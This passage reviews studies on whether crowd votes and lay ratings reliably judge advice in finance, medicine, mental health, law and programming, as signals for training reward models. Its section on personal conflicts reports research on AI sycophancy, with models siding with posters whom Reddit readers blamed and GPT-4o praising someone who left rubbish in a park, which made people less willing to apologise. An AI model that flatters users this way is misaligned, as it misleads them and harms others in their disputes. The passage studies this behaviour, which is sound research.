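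Follower counts are also only a rough measure of crowd approval. Like reputation scores, they attach to a person rather than a single tip, and some people follow an influencer for entertainment. Still, a system that learned to imitate the most-followed accounts on that network would have learned mostly from people whose tips lost money.

### Popular rules for saving and debt

Outcomes are much less useful for judging savings plans, which take decades to play out. James Choi, a finance professor at Yale, therefore used economic theory as the standard in *Popular Personal Financial Advice versus the Professors* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2022), which compares the advice in fifty of the most popular personal finance books with what economists' models recommend.

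Popular financial advice and standard economic models often differ on saving. In the models, people try to keep their spending fairly steady over their lives. A trainee doctor who expects a much higher salary in ten years should therefore save little now, or even borrow, and save heavily later. Popular books tend to recommend saving a steady share of income from the start, so that it becomes a habit. The models usually assume that the doctor will start saving when the time comes. Someone who has spent every pay rise for ten years may find that hard, so the popular rule could work better for them.

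Popular authors and economists sometimes give similar investment advice for different reasons. Both often recommend holding a smaller share of stocks with age. Popular authors tend to say that stocks become safe if people hold them for long enough. But if yearly returns are independent, with a standard deviation of 18%, then over 25 years the uncertainty in the *average* yearly return shrinks to 18%/√25 = 3.6%. The uncertainty in the *total* return, which determines how much money people have for retirement, grows to about 18% × √25 = 90%, measured in logarithms. Economists usually argue that young people can take more risk with their savings because they have decades of wages ahead of them, which act somewhat like a safe bond. An expert who grades the reasoning might therefore fail the popular answer despite agreeing with its recommendation.

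Debt repayment is the clearest case of a popular rule that can cost more in interest but may still be good advice. Economists recommend paying off the debt with the highest interest rate first. Several popular authors recommend starting with the smallest balance, a method known as the debt snowball, because clearing a debt encourages people to keep going.

Suppose a woman owes $1,000 at 6% and $5,000 at 24%, and has $1,000 to spare. Clearing the smaller debt first, as the snowball method recommends, saves her $60 a year in interest. Putting the money towards the larger debt would save $240, so the snowball costs her $180 a year at first. But if the satisfaction of clearing a debt leads her to pay an extra $750 off the larger one, she saves another $180 a year and makes up the difference. Whether it would have that effect depends on her.

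Choi argues that popular advice often rests on fallacies, but that it also accounts for limited willpower and is usually easy to follow without a calculator. The comparison can't show whether popular books give better advice than less popular ones, because all fifty were popular, and readers may like a simple rule whether or not it suits them. But Choi's argument does mean that an expert's rating can depend on how the researcher words the question. An economist would tell the woman to pay down the 24% debt when asked which plan costs her less if she sticks to it, but might choose the snowball when asked which plan she is more likely to finish.

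## Blind ratings of health and personal advice

Researchers who audit a forum have to work with votes from readers who could see each answer's score, author and place on the page. In a blind rating experiment, researchers remove these influences by hiding each answer's source and popularity and usually showing the answers in random order. Raters can't copy earlier voters, and early answers get no head start. Everyone also reads the same text, whereas forum users may edit their answers between votes. Experimenters can also choose which answers to compare, including the less popular ones that the dermatologists didn't grade in the audit of Reddit's diagnoses.

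These experiments are less realistic than audits. Most raters are paid participants imagining a problem they don't have. Unlike some forum voters, they didn't pick the question because they knew something about it, and they can't read comments, such as a nurse's objection to the advice.

### Accurate and inaccurate medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether lay people notice inaccurate medical advice. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where registered doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, giving 3 points for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no". The 56% of AI answers that received at least 10 of the 12 possible points were classed as high in accuracy, and the other 44% as low.

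The team recruited 300 lay people, 100 for each of three experiments. In the experiment that compared ratings, the 96 people who passed the screening each read ten questions and one answer to each, without knowing who or what had written the answers. The answers came at random from a pool of 90: 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. The figures below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

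| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Found it trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants were about as willing to follow low-accuracy AI answers as doctors' answers, and the differences in the "would follow" row were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.094). They rated the high-accuracy AI answers slightly above the low-accuracy ones for validity, trust and completeness. If ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random trust rating for a high-accuracy answer would exceed one for a low-accuracy answer about 56% of the time, compared with 54% for willingness to follow the advice. Averaging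 many people's ratings could better distinguish the high-accuracy answers from the low-accuracy ones, but not where most people believe the same wrong answer.

One question shows how hard it was for lay raters to spot a poor answer. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the air usually leaks from a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but that this was not guaranteed. Its answer is short, cautious and easy to read, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording that it misses the cause.

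The doctors' answers scored lowest on most measures, perhaps because participants found them harder to understand. The three kinds of answer didn't differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula, but some of the doctors' answers were hasty and full of typing errors, which readers could notice without medical knowledge.

An answer could also be labelled "low accuracy" without any physician rejecting it. One "yes" and three "maybes" scored 9 points, which counted as low. The physicians who set the labels knew that AI had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians rate AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy, strength or completeness. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower on all three. A blind panel might therefore have rated some of the "low accuracy" answers higher,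 which would mean that lay raters had a smaller difference to notice.

GPT-3 also answered each question only once, so participants never chose between a high-accuracy and a low-accuracy answer to the same question, as they would have to when labeling preferences. The experiment is better evidence that lay people trust some doubtful answers than that they prefer them to good ones.

In another experiment, the researchers randomly told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI help. The "doctor" label increased trust in high-accuracy AI answers but had no significant effect on trust in low-accuracy ones. Readers could have sensed something wrong with the bad answers. The difference could also be due to chance, since the 100 participants were spread over three labels and three kinds of answer.

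People sometimes follow a verdict that comes with no reasoning. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people how sure they were that each of ten health statements was true, on a scale from −10 to 10. They then showed them the verdict of a simulated AI fact-checker. Some participants saw only that the statement was likely to be true or false, and half of those verdicts were wrong. More than half of people still moved towards the AI's view. Others also saw a plausible or a plainly bad explanation, but receiving any verdict often mattered more than which kind it was.

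Deferring was reasonable for people who thought they were testing a working fact-checker. But deference makes stated willingness to follow advice harder to interpret, because that willingness may reflect trust in the supposed source. Shekar and colleagues asked participants to imagine putting the question to their own doctor, which may have made every answer seem more authoritative.

### Manner and effect in mental health advice

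Therapists and lay people can prefer the same answers without knowing which ones help. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public message board where licensed therapists answer questions about problems such as depression and anxiety. They paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They then asked 150 lay people and 23 licensed therapists to each rate both answers to three of the questions, without telling them that AI might have written some of the answers.

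Lay people and therapists both rated the AI answers higher for clarity, answering the question, encouragement, respect and overall quality. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable. Among lay people, every difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. The therapists' result is less secure because it rests on only 69 pairs of ratings. All 18 of their comparisons (six qualities for each of three models) favoured AI at the usual 5% significance level, but only three met the stricter threshold the researchers used to account for running many tests.

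Similar averages don't mean that the two groups preferred the same answers. Suppose lay people and therapists each prefer the AI answer in 70% of pairs, for unrelated reasons. They will still agree on

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$$

of pairs, simply because both like AI answers in general. A reward model could learn that shared taste from lay ratings without learning to recognise the better of two AI answers, which is the choice it has to make in training.

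Most of the qualities in the survey also concern manner, such as whether an answer is clear, encouraging and respectful, which any reader can judge. Professional acceptability is closer to a measure of substance, but an acceptable answer may still do little to help the person who asked. Nobody followed up with the people who asked the questions, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly rated answer could have more therapeutic value. For example, a man who complains that his wife nags him about his drinking may much prefer a reply about setting boundaries to one that asks how much he drinks.

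The AI answers were also much longer. The reported effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen ChatGPT answer would be longer than a randomly chosen therapist's answer 98% of the time, and a Gemini answer would be longer 83% of the time. The therapists' answers were easier to read according to a formula based on word and sentence length, yet raters found the AI answers clearer. The raters may have mistaken thoroughness for clarity. The therapists were also writing for a public message board, where they couldn't ask the follow-up questions they would ask a patient.

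Before the survey, the researchers read every answer to make sure none was harmful. This protected participants, but it also removed the answers on which lay people and therapists would be most likely to disagree. The results therefore apply only to harmless answers.

Despite the AI's higher ratings, about 76% of the lay people said they would rather seek help from a human therapist. Of the therapists, 70% were "extremely unlikely" to recommend AI for the kind of advice a therapy session provides, and only 4% were at least somewhat likely to. A single written answer doesn't show some of what participants value in a therapist, such as accountability and knowledge of the patient.

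### Two Reddit comments on the same problem

None of these experiments used votes, but *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared comments with different vote scores on the same post. The researchers chose 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they took the comment with the highest vote score and the comment at the 90th percentile of scores in the thread, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 write two more answers.

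Each of the 161 raters judged all four answers to two posts, in random order and with the sources hidden. They rated each answer on six qualities from 1 to 7, then ranked the answers twice, first by overall effectiveness and then by likely benefit over the next few months.

On average, the raters scored the top comment above the 90th-percentile one for every quality, including likely effectiveness. So the votes partly reflected quality that raters could judge from the text alone. The paper gives these averages only in a chart, and its planned significance tests all involved AI answers. None compared the two Reddit comments with each other, so the gap between them could be partly due to chance.

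Exact figures are available from a smaller check, in which three of the paper's co-authors rated answers to 20 newer posts:

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Top comment | 90th-percentile comment | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to be effective | 4.73 | 4.07 | 5.98 |
| Clear and thorough | 4.62 | 3.70 | 6.35 |
| Supportive and respectful | 5.03 | 4.37 | 6.57 |
| Tailored to the person | 5.00 | 4.20 | 5.92 |
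| More pleasing than objective | 3.45 | 3.28 | 5.03 |
| Would seek advice from again | 4.67 | 3.80 | 6.33 |

The co-authors also ranked the three answers, with 3 points for the best and 1 for the worst. GPT-4o averaged 2.72, the top comment 1.88 and the 90th-percentile comment 1.40. These averages are enough to estimate pairwise agreement. An answer's score is one point plus one for each rival it beats, so the top comment beat 0.88 rivals on average. GPT-4o lost to only 0.28 rivals on average, so the top comment can't have beaten it more than 28% of the time. The rest of its wins came against the other Reddit comment, which it must have beaten in at least

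$$0.88 - 0.28 = 60\%$$

of rankings. If at least half of GPT-4o's losses were to the stronger Reddit comment, as seems likely, the figure is at most 0.88 − 0.14 = 74%. Votes and raters therefore agreed on somewhere between 60% and 74% of these pairs. Three people who helped to write the paper are a very small panel, however, and they knew what it was testing.

Using a 90th-percentile comment made this a fairly demanding test, because in a thread with 30 comments it would rank only about three places below the top. Votes would probably separate good comments from bad ones more reliably, although some of the bad ones would be jokes or insults that readers could reject without votes.

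The test may not have compared votes with expert judgment. Kumar and colleagues call their raters "experts" throughout but concede that "they may not technically be". The raters were recruited through Prolific, a site for paid studies, and reported working as teachers, human resources staff, coaches, therapists, nutritionists or similar. A study-skills teacher may know a lot about procrastination, but a recruitment consultant has no obvious advantage over a longtime member of the forum. The result may show only that two groups of thoughtful lay people like the same comments.

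Votes should also be fairly reliable for advice on self-discipline. Many readers have tried to get up earlier or stop putting off work, and they find out within weeks whether a method helped. But they won't notice if it helped only because they were already motivated.

Both AI models scored higher than both Reddit comments. In one thread, an unemployed 31-year-old man wrote that fitness was the only thing going well in his life. The top comment was a single sentence suggesting that he become a fitness instructor. GPT-4o gave him five numbered suggestions, including small goals, a routine, old friends and a therapist. It also mentioned personal training, but as one idea among many. A rater could easily prefer the longer answer because it seems more complete, even though the man might be more likely to act on the shorter one.

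A second experiment, with 49 raters, suggests that length may have mattered. The researchers had a language model revise the top Reddit comments in two ways. The versions in which it found and filled gaps ranked best overall, and their average length grew from 113 words to 317. The versions with only the changes that earlier raters had asked for averaged 120 words and ranked last. The longer comments may also have contained better advice, so this doesn't prove that raters rewarded length for its own sake.

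The wording of the question also affected the ranking. When asked about benefit over several months, raters put GPT-4o's own revised answers first and the longer Reddit comments behind them. These ratings were still predictions by people who wouldn't be following the advice. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues, who report in their title that people readily follow personal advice from AI "but it does not improve their well-being".

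### Askers and bystanders in personal conflicts

The co-authors in the smaller check thought GPT-4o tried harder to please than the Reddit commenters did, yet still ranked it first. Trying to please probably does little harm when someone wants advice on getting up earlier, but when the advice is about a quarrel, it can harm the other person, who isn't there to object.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The researchers used r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether the poster was in the wrong. They collected 2,000 posts on which the top comment blamed the poster and asked each model for its own verdict. On average, the models sided with the poster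 in 51% of cases.

In an example reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to have left a bag of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted reply explained that the park has no bins because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The 51% figure doesn't measure how much more lenient the models are than people. The human comparison figure is zero only because the researchers selected posts where the crowd's verdict went against the poster. Any judge who sometimes disagrees with Reddit, in either direction, would look lenient on those posts.

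The experiments on people provide better evidence. The published version of the study, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Science*, reports three, with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit dilemmas and read one reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. They didn't know that the crowd had blamed the poster. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

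The table gives the estimated effect of an approving reply, compared with a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
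| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to repair the relationship. In their messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

On the four Reddit dilemmas, the top-voted comment blamed the poster, but people in the poster's position preferred a reply that didn't. Bystanders' votes would therefore count against the approving reply, while a thumbs-up from the asker would reward it. Training on askers' ratings can make a model more sycophantic.

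Bystanders have less reason than the poster to want the poster to be right, and they may find it easier to think about the other person. Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than disapproving ones. Participants were about equally likely to call approving and disapproving AI objective. An asker can hardly tell whether a reply is impartial, even after reading it, because a reply biased in their favour can look fair.

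The preference for approval was modest. In the live chats, the reported margin of error implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With that much spread, a random rating of an approving chat would be higher than a random rating of a disapproving one about 59% of the time. Any single pair would be weak evidence of the preference, but a reward model trained on thousands of pairs could easily learn it.

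Warmth doesn't explain these results. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers wrote each reply in both a friendly and a machine-like style, and the style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the other experiment, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the supposedly human replies 0.64 points higher for quality, but an approving reply influenced them about as much under either label. So when people know the source, their ratings can be a poor guide to how much the advice will affect them.

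These experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones and did not include neutral replies, which the researchers explain participants often took as approval. But without a neutral reply for comparison, nobody can tell how much the approving replies made people stubborn and how much the disapproving ones made them contrite. People might also have preferred a tactful reply that laid out both sides.

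The live chats had no crowd verdict to compare with the participants' ratings. Some participants may have been right about their conflict. If so, a chatbot that kept telling them otherwise was giving bad advice, and they had good reason to rate it lower. The finding that approval makes people less willing to apologise still holds, but whether that is harmful depends on who was at fault.

Even for the imagined conflicts, the standard is only Reddit users' opinion. According to Stanford University (2026), the crowd "universally" blamed the poster in the dilemmas, but the study took the verdict from the top comment, which doesn't require everyone to agree. Cheng and colleagues checked their results on AI verdicts against the judgments of paid online workers and reached similar conclusions, but those workers are also lay people and read only the poster's side of the story. A family mediator might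 agree with the crowd about who was at fault and still advise against opening with a verdict.

The participants in these experiments rated the replies before acting on them, as most people do when they give a chatbot a thumbs-up. The usual reason for trusting the asker, that they have tried the advice, therefore doesn't apply. They might prefer a different reply a month later, after an apology or another argument.

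The experiments don't fully separate the effect of being the asker from other differences between the groups. Reddit voters chose to read the posts and could see other people's comments, while the participants were paid to read one reply alone. Researchers could test this by recruiting one group of people, showing them both replies, and randomly assigning each person to imagine being the poster, the other person in the conflict or an uninvolved reader. If the uninvolved readers preferred the disapproving reply and the imagined posters didn't, the asker's stake in the answer would explain the gap. If both preferred the approving reply, bystanders' ratings would be a much weaker check on sycophancy than the Reddit verdicts suggest.

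## Blind ratings of legal, programming and explanatory answers

Lay people also prefer a chatbot's legal advice to a lawyer's, at least when they don't know who wrote it. For programming and general explanatory answers, researchers have also studied why people choose one answer over another and which mistakes they overlook.

### Legal advice from lawyers and GPT-4o

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 100, 78 and 110 UK residents. All three used the same 18 cases, six each on traffic, planning and property law, modelled on questions from the Reddit forum r/LegalAdviceUK. GPT-4o and a lawyer specialising in the relevant field each answered every case. In the first two experiments, each participant read one answer to each case, nine by lawyers and nine by GPT-4o. They rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident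 acting on each answer.

| Average willingness to act, 1 to 9 | GPT-4o | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, participants were more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice than on the lawyers', and a second experiment with new participants had the same result. If the differences were roughly normally distributed, about 71% of participants in the first experiment and 64% in the second rated GPT-4o's advice higher on average. When participants knew the source, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The labels seem to have helped the lawyers, but the evidence is weak. The researchers calculated that the data are only about 1.6 times as likely if the labels changed the gap as if they didn't.

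In the third experiment, participants guessed whether a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. Their discrimination score was 0.59, which means that, given one answer from a lawyer and one from GPT-4o, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to be by a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three of GPT-4o's answers opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed only for the third experiment. These phrases may have raised GPT-4o's ratings a little in the first two.

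Nobody checked whether the advice was correct, so the study doesn't show whether people prefer mistaken advice. One published case suggests checking would be worthwhile. Someone building a metal fence wrote that the council had refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying with the council. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, someone who followed GPT-4o's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build. Each participant saw only one of the two answers, so they could not notice the contradiction.

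The lawyers' answers had weaknesses that any reader could see. In another case, a landlord had allowed a dog and later pointed to a "no pets" clause. The lawyer mentions two legal avenues but describes only one, and calls it a hard argument to make. GPT-4o's answer is more hopeful and suggests contacting Shelter, a housing charity. A worried tenant could reasonably find that more useful, even if the lawyer's view of the law is better.

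Each field also had only one lawyer. The statistical tests suggest that other participants would react the same way to these answers, but not that other lawyers would do as badly. Lawyers don't usually give clients one-paragraph summaries, and the three who took part were unpaid.

### Explanations, scores and accepted marks on Stack Overflow

Readers on a real site can see more than an answer's text. *The impact of surface features on choice of (in)secure answers* (van der Linden, Williams and colleagues, 2022) tested which features influence people who read a Stack Overflow thread without taking part in it. The experiment had 1,188 participants and varied the answers' scores, accepted marks, level of explanation and security.

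The amount of explanation affected which answer participants chose (*p* < 0.01), but the score and the accepted mark had no significant effect. Participants' stated reasons suggest that an answer's appearance gave them false confidence, whether or not the code worked or was secure. The researchers conclude that votes do little to steer readers away from insecure answers. Even readers who followed the votes might have gained little, since the audit of Java answers found no clear relation between scores and security.

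A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow*, Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) had 91 people rate code on a simulated version of the site. Participants found code more helpful when it contained comments, which are notes explaining what each part does. Novices preferred a block of comments to notes scattered between the lines. The answer's score and position on the page made no significant difference. Figl and colleagues describe the 1,188-person experiment as showing that developers often choose answers by score and acceptance, but that experiment's abstract reports the opposite.

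Neither result rules out herding on Stack Overflow itself. Participants in an experiment read the answers they are shown, whereas a visitor to the site may stop at the first answer, and the score helps determine which answer comes first. But once people have read several answers, a good explanation seems to influence them more than other people's approval.

Rewarding explanation makes sense up to a point, because someone who understands a piece of code can adapt it and may spot a mistake. But a clear explanation can be wrong, and comments can misdescribe the code. Figl and colleagues cite a study of 899 comments in which misleading comments were among the most common faults.

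### Programmers who preferred wrong answers

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024) is the best-known comparison of chatbot and human programming answers, but it is now mainly of historical interest because the model it tested is long outdated. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers.

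The user study was small, but it is still informative about how people judge answers. Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, each had 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with accepted human ones on up to eight questions. They could run the code and search the web, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They rated 56 pairs in total, preferred the ChatGPT answer 35% of the time and failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time.

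Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong. Kabir and colleagues had chosen five questions that ChatGPT got wrong and three that it got right, so about 63% of the preferred answers would have been wrong if participants had ignored correctness entirely. Participants preferred a ChatGPT answer only about 20 times, so the difference could easily be chance and doesn't show that they were drawn to errors.

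The programmers did fairly well. They preferred the human answer in 65% of pairs and rated human answers as more correct (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.21). All twelve ran some of the code, but they got through about five questions each, which left around four minutes to check each pair of answers. They were most likely to miss errors that took a long time to verify, such as those that required reading lengthy documentation.

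Seven of the twelve participants said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors. With so few people, a real link could go undetected.

*When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) is a newer equivalent of Kabir and colleagues' study. It compares accepted Stack Overflow answers with answers from GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4, on questions about the languages engineers use to describe computer chips. Participants found the AI answer more readable in 58.3% of comparisons and the human answer more readable in 35.1%, with the rest tied. The 58.3% isn't comparable with the 35% preference for AI in the earlier study, which asked which answer people preferred overall, and a more readable answer can still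 be wrong.

Better models make fewer mistakes, so a rater who trusts their answers will be misled less often. But human ratings won't necessarily become more reliable, because if the obvious mistakes disappear first, the rest could be harder to notice than GPT-3.5's were.

### Experts and upvoted explanations

As a side check in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested whether votes pick out the better of two human answers. Studies that compare human answers with AI answers can't show this. For each of 65 questions from the Reddit forums r/explainlikeimfive (where people ask for simple explanations) and r/AskHistorians, experts chose between a highly upvoted answer and one with fewer upvotes.

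The experts preferred the answer with more upvotes 62.4% of the time when each of the seven fields is weighted equally. Counting every judgment equally gives 74 out of 115, or 64%.

The study also makes it possible to estimate the agreement ceiling in the four fields that had more than one expert. Xu and colleagues report agreement as Fleiss' kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When there are two options, people agree by chance at least half the time, so the experts must have agreed on at least

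$$\frac{1+\kappa}{2}$$

of the pairs. In biology, for example, κ was 0.52, which gives at least 76%.

| Field | Experts | Preferred the higher-voted answer | Expert agreement, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 80% | 82% |
| Biology | 3 | 77% | 76% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 70% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 60% | 70% |
| Law | 1 | 60% | – |
| Physics | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| Technology | 1 | 40% | – |

In biology and history, the votes matched an expert about as often as another expert did. In physics, they did no better than guessing. On average across the four fields, the votes' agreement with experts was about 64% of the way from chance to the level of agreement between experts. The true figure is probably lower, because the kappas also include comparisons with AI answers, on which the experts agreed less.

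The samples are too small to support firm comparisons between fields. Most fields had ten pairs of human answers and history had five, so two or three different choices would change the order. The law result comes from one expert's ten judgments. Even the overall figure of 64% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Still, it suggests that votes on general explanations contain some information about quality, though a reward model would also learn from the many pairs on which voters and experts disagree.

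The experts had to write a paragraph explaining each choice. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from crowdworkers who had judged answers for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor 12 times for the experts and 6 times for the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were more likely to decide based on brevity or specific detail. The two groups cited ease of understanding equally often, and it was the most common deciding factor for both.

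The comparison is limited because the two groups judged different questions and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which gave the experts more room to mention any given quality. But the difference in length can't explain why the crowdworkers mentioned brevity and detail more often.

Experts can also reward an answer for looking complete. In one example, a biology expert preferred an AI explanation of baldness because it gave two causes, hormones and the environment, while the human answer gave only one theory. The environmental cause, that the sides of the head get less sun, is not an established reason for the usual pattern of hair loss. The expert did notice that both answers left out genetics.

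### How much experts agree about newer AI answers

Disagreement among experts is a bigger problem with the long reports that AI research tools now write. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five people with advanced degrees, four of them in computer science, to rank sets of three reports on computer science questions. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. The experts agreed only 55% of the time. They could declare ties, so guessing would probably have given less than 50%, but 55% is still a low ceiling for agreement with experts. For other collections of research questions, Hwang and colleagues list agreement between 68% and 84%.

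*SciArena* (2025) is more encouraging. It collected 20,832 votes on AI answers to scientific questions, found high agreement when a second expert with a closely matching background judged the same pair, and concluded that votes from its wider community were reliable. But most of its users are researchers, and its checks could count a vote as acceptable even when the opposite choice could also be justified. The results are evidence that people can vote well on subjects close to their own work, but they don't show that the general public can.

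Agreement may have been higher than in the study of research reports partly because the experts were more closely matched. A degree in computer science doesn't make someone an expert on every question in the field, and Hwang and colleagues found that raters' depth of expertise affected their assessments. A study that compares lay people with experts from a neighbouring speciality may therefore underestimate how much the right expert would notice.

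### Confident wording and factual errors

Confident wording can make lay raters miss factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

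| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers had the fewest errors, whereas the researchers found the most errors in them. The crowdworkers reported over half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones.

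The second finding is better supported than the first. The researchers' percentages correspond to about 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, so the assertive answers may not really have been less accurate. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between the crowdworkers' and researchers' error counts for assertive answers is much too large to be chance.

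The researchers weren't specialists in the subjects, and they knew what they were testing, but they took more care than the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' rate of pay implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several kinds of error. People with more time might have found more mistakes, although voters on a public site probably spend even less time checking.

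Assertive answers also got higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. People may describe an answer as assertive when it is good, so this doesn't prove that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. A separate analysis found that factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusing to answer did. Someone who rates an answer highly may therefore have missed an error, or noticed it and not minded much.

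### Features that win lay approval

Lay raters of legal, programming and explanatory answers often favor those that look like the finished work of someone who knows the subject. They don't consistently favor long answers or simple language.

| Feature | Law | Programming | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds authoritative | Not tested separately | Polished explanations made some wrong answers convincing | Went with higher quality ratings |
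| Explains more or gives details | Not tested separately | Changed which answer readers chose | Crowdworkers favoured specific details |
| Easy to read | The harder text won | Comments made code seem more helpful | The most common deciding factor |
| Longer | The shorter text won | ChatGPT's longer answers usually lost | Raters liked length until answers became repetitive |

Law is the exception on both length and readability. GPT-4o's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words to their 170, but harder to read by a standard readability formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. GPT-4o also tended to organise its advice better, so an answer with many long words could still have been easier to follow than its score indicates.

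Most of these features are also virtues, and a knowledgeable writer often has good reason to sound confident, so it's hard to tell from votes alone whether raters are making a mistake. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on a French government-backed chatbot comparison site, notes that earlier work on a public leaderboard could adjust for style but couldn't establish whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. Experiments can separate the two by changing the wording but not the facts. Hosking and colleagues nearly did this, but their instructions may also have changed what the models claimed.

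### Errors that lay raters miss

The errors lay raters miss are mostly ones they can't find by reading the answer. They can see a refusal or a repeated paragraph, but they need prior knowledge or an outside source to notice a false fact, an insecure line of code or a missing legal exception. In a separate experiment by Hosking and colleagues, which didn't vary how assertively the models wrote, crowdworkers agreed with one another most about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) and least about factual errors (0.64).

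One such error is accepting a mistake in the question. In one of the UK cases, someone asked about a parent's ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated the name as if it were correct and advised on the offence. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which changes what the offence is. The asker would have had no reason to object to the wrong name in the answer, since they had supplied it.

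Omissions are probably even harder to notice. In *LexPilot* (2026), 16 undergraduates read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as the plaintiff. Law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential. The others included 68.1%, although their messages were nearly as long. People who don't know which facts matter are unlikely to notice when nobody asks for them. That would explain why advice given without asking which state someone lives in can still be popular, though the experiment didn't test whether people notice such omissions.

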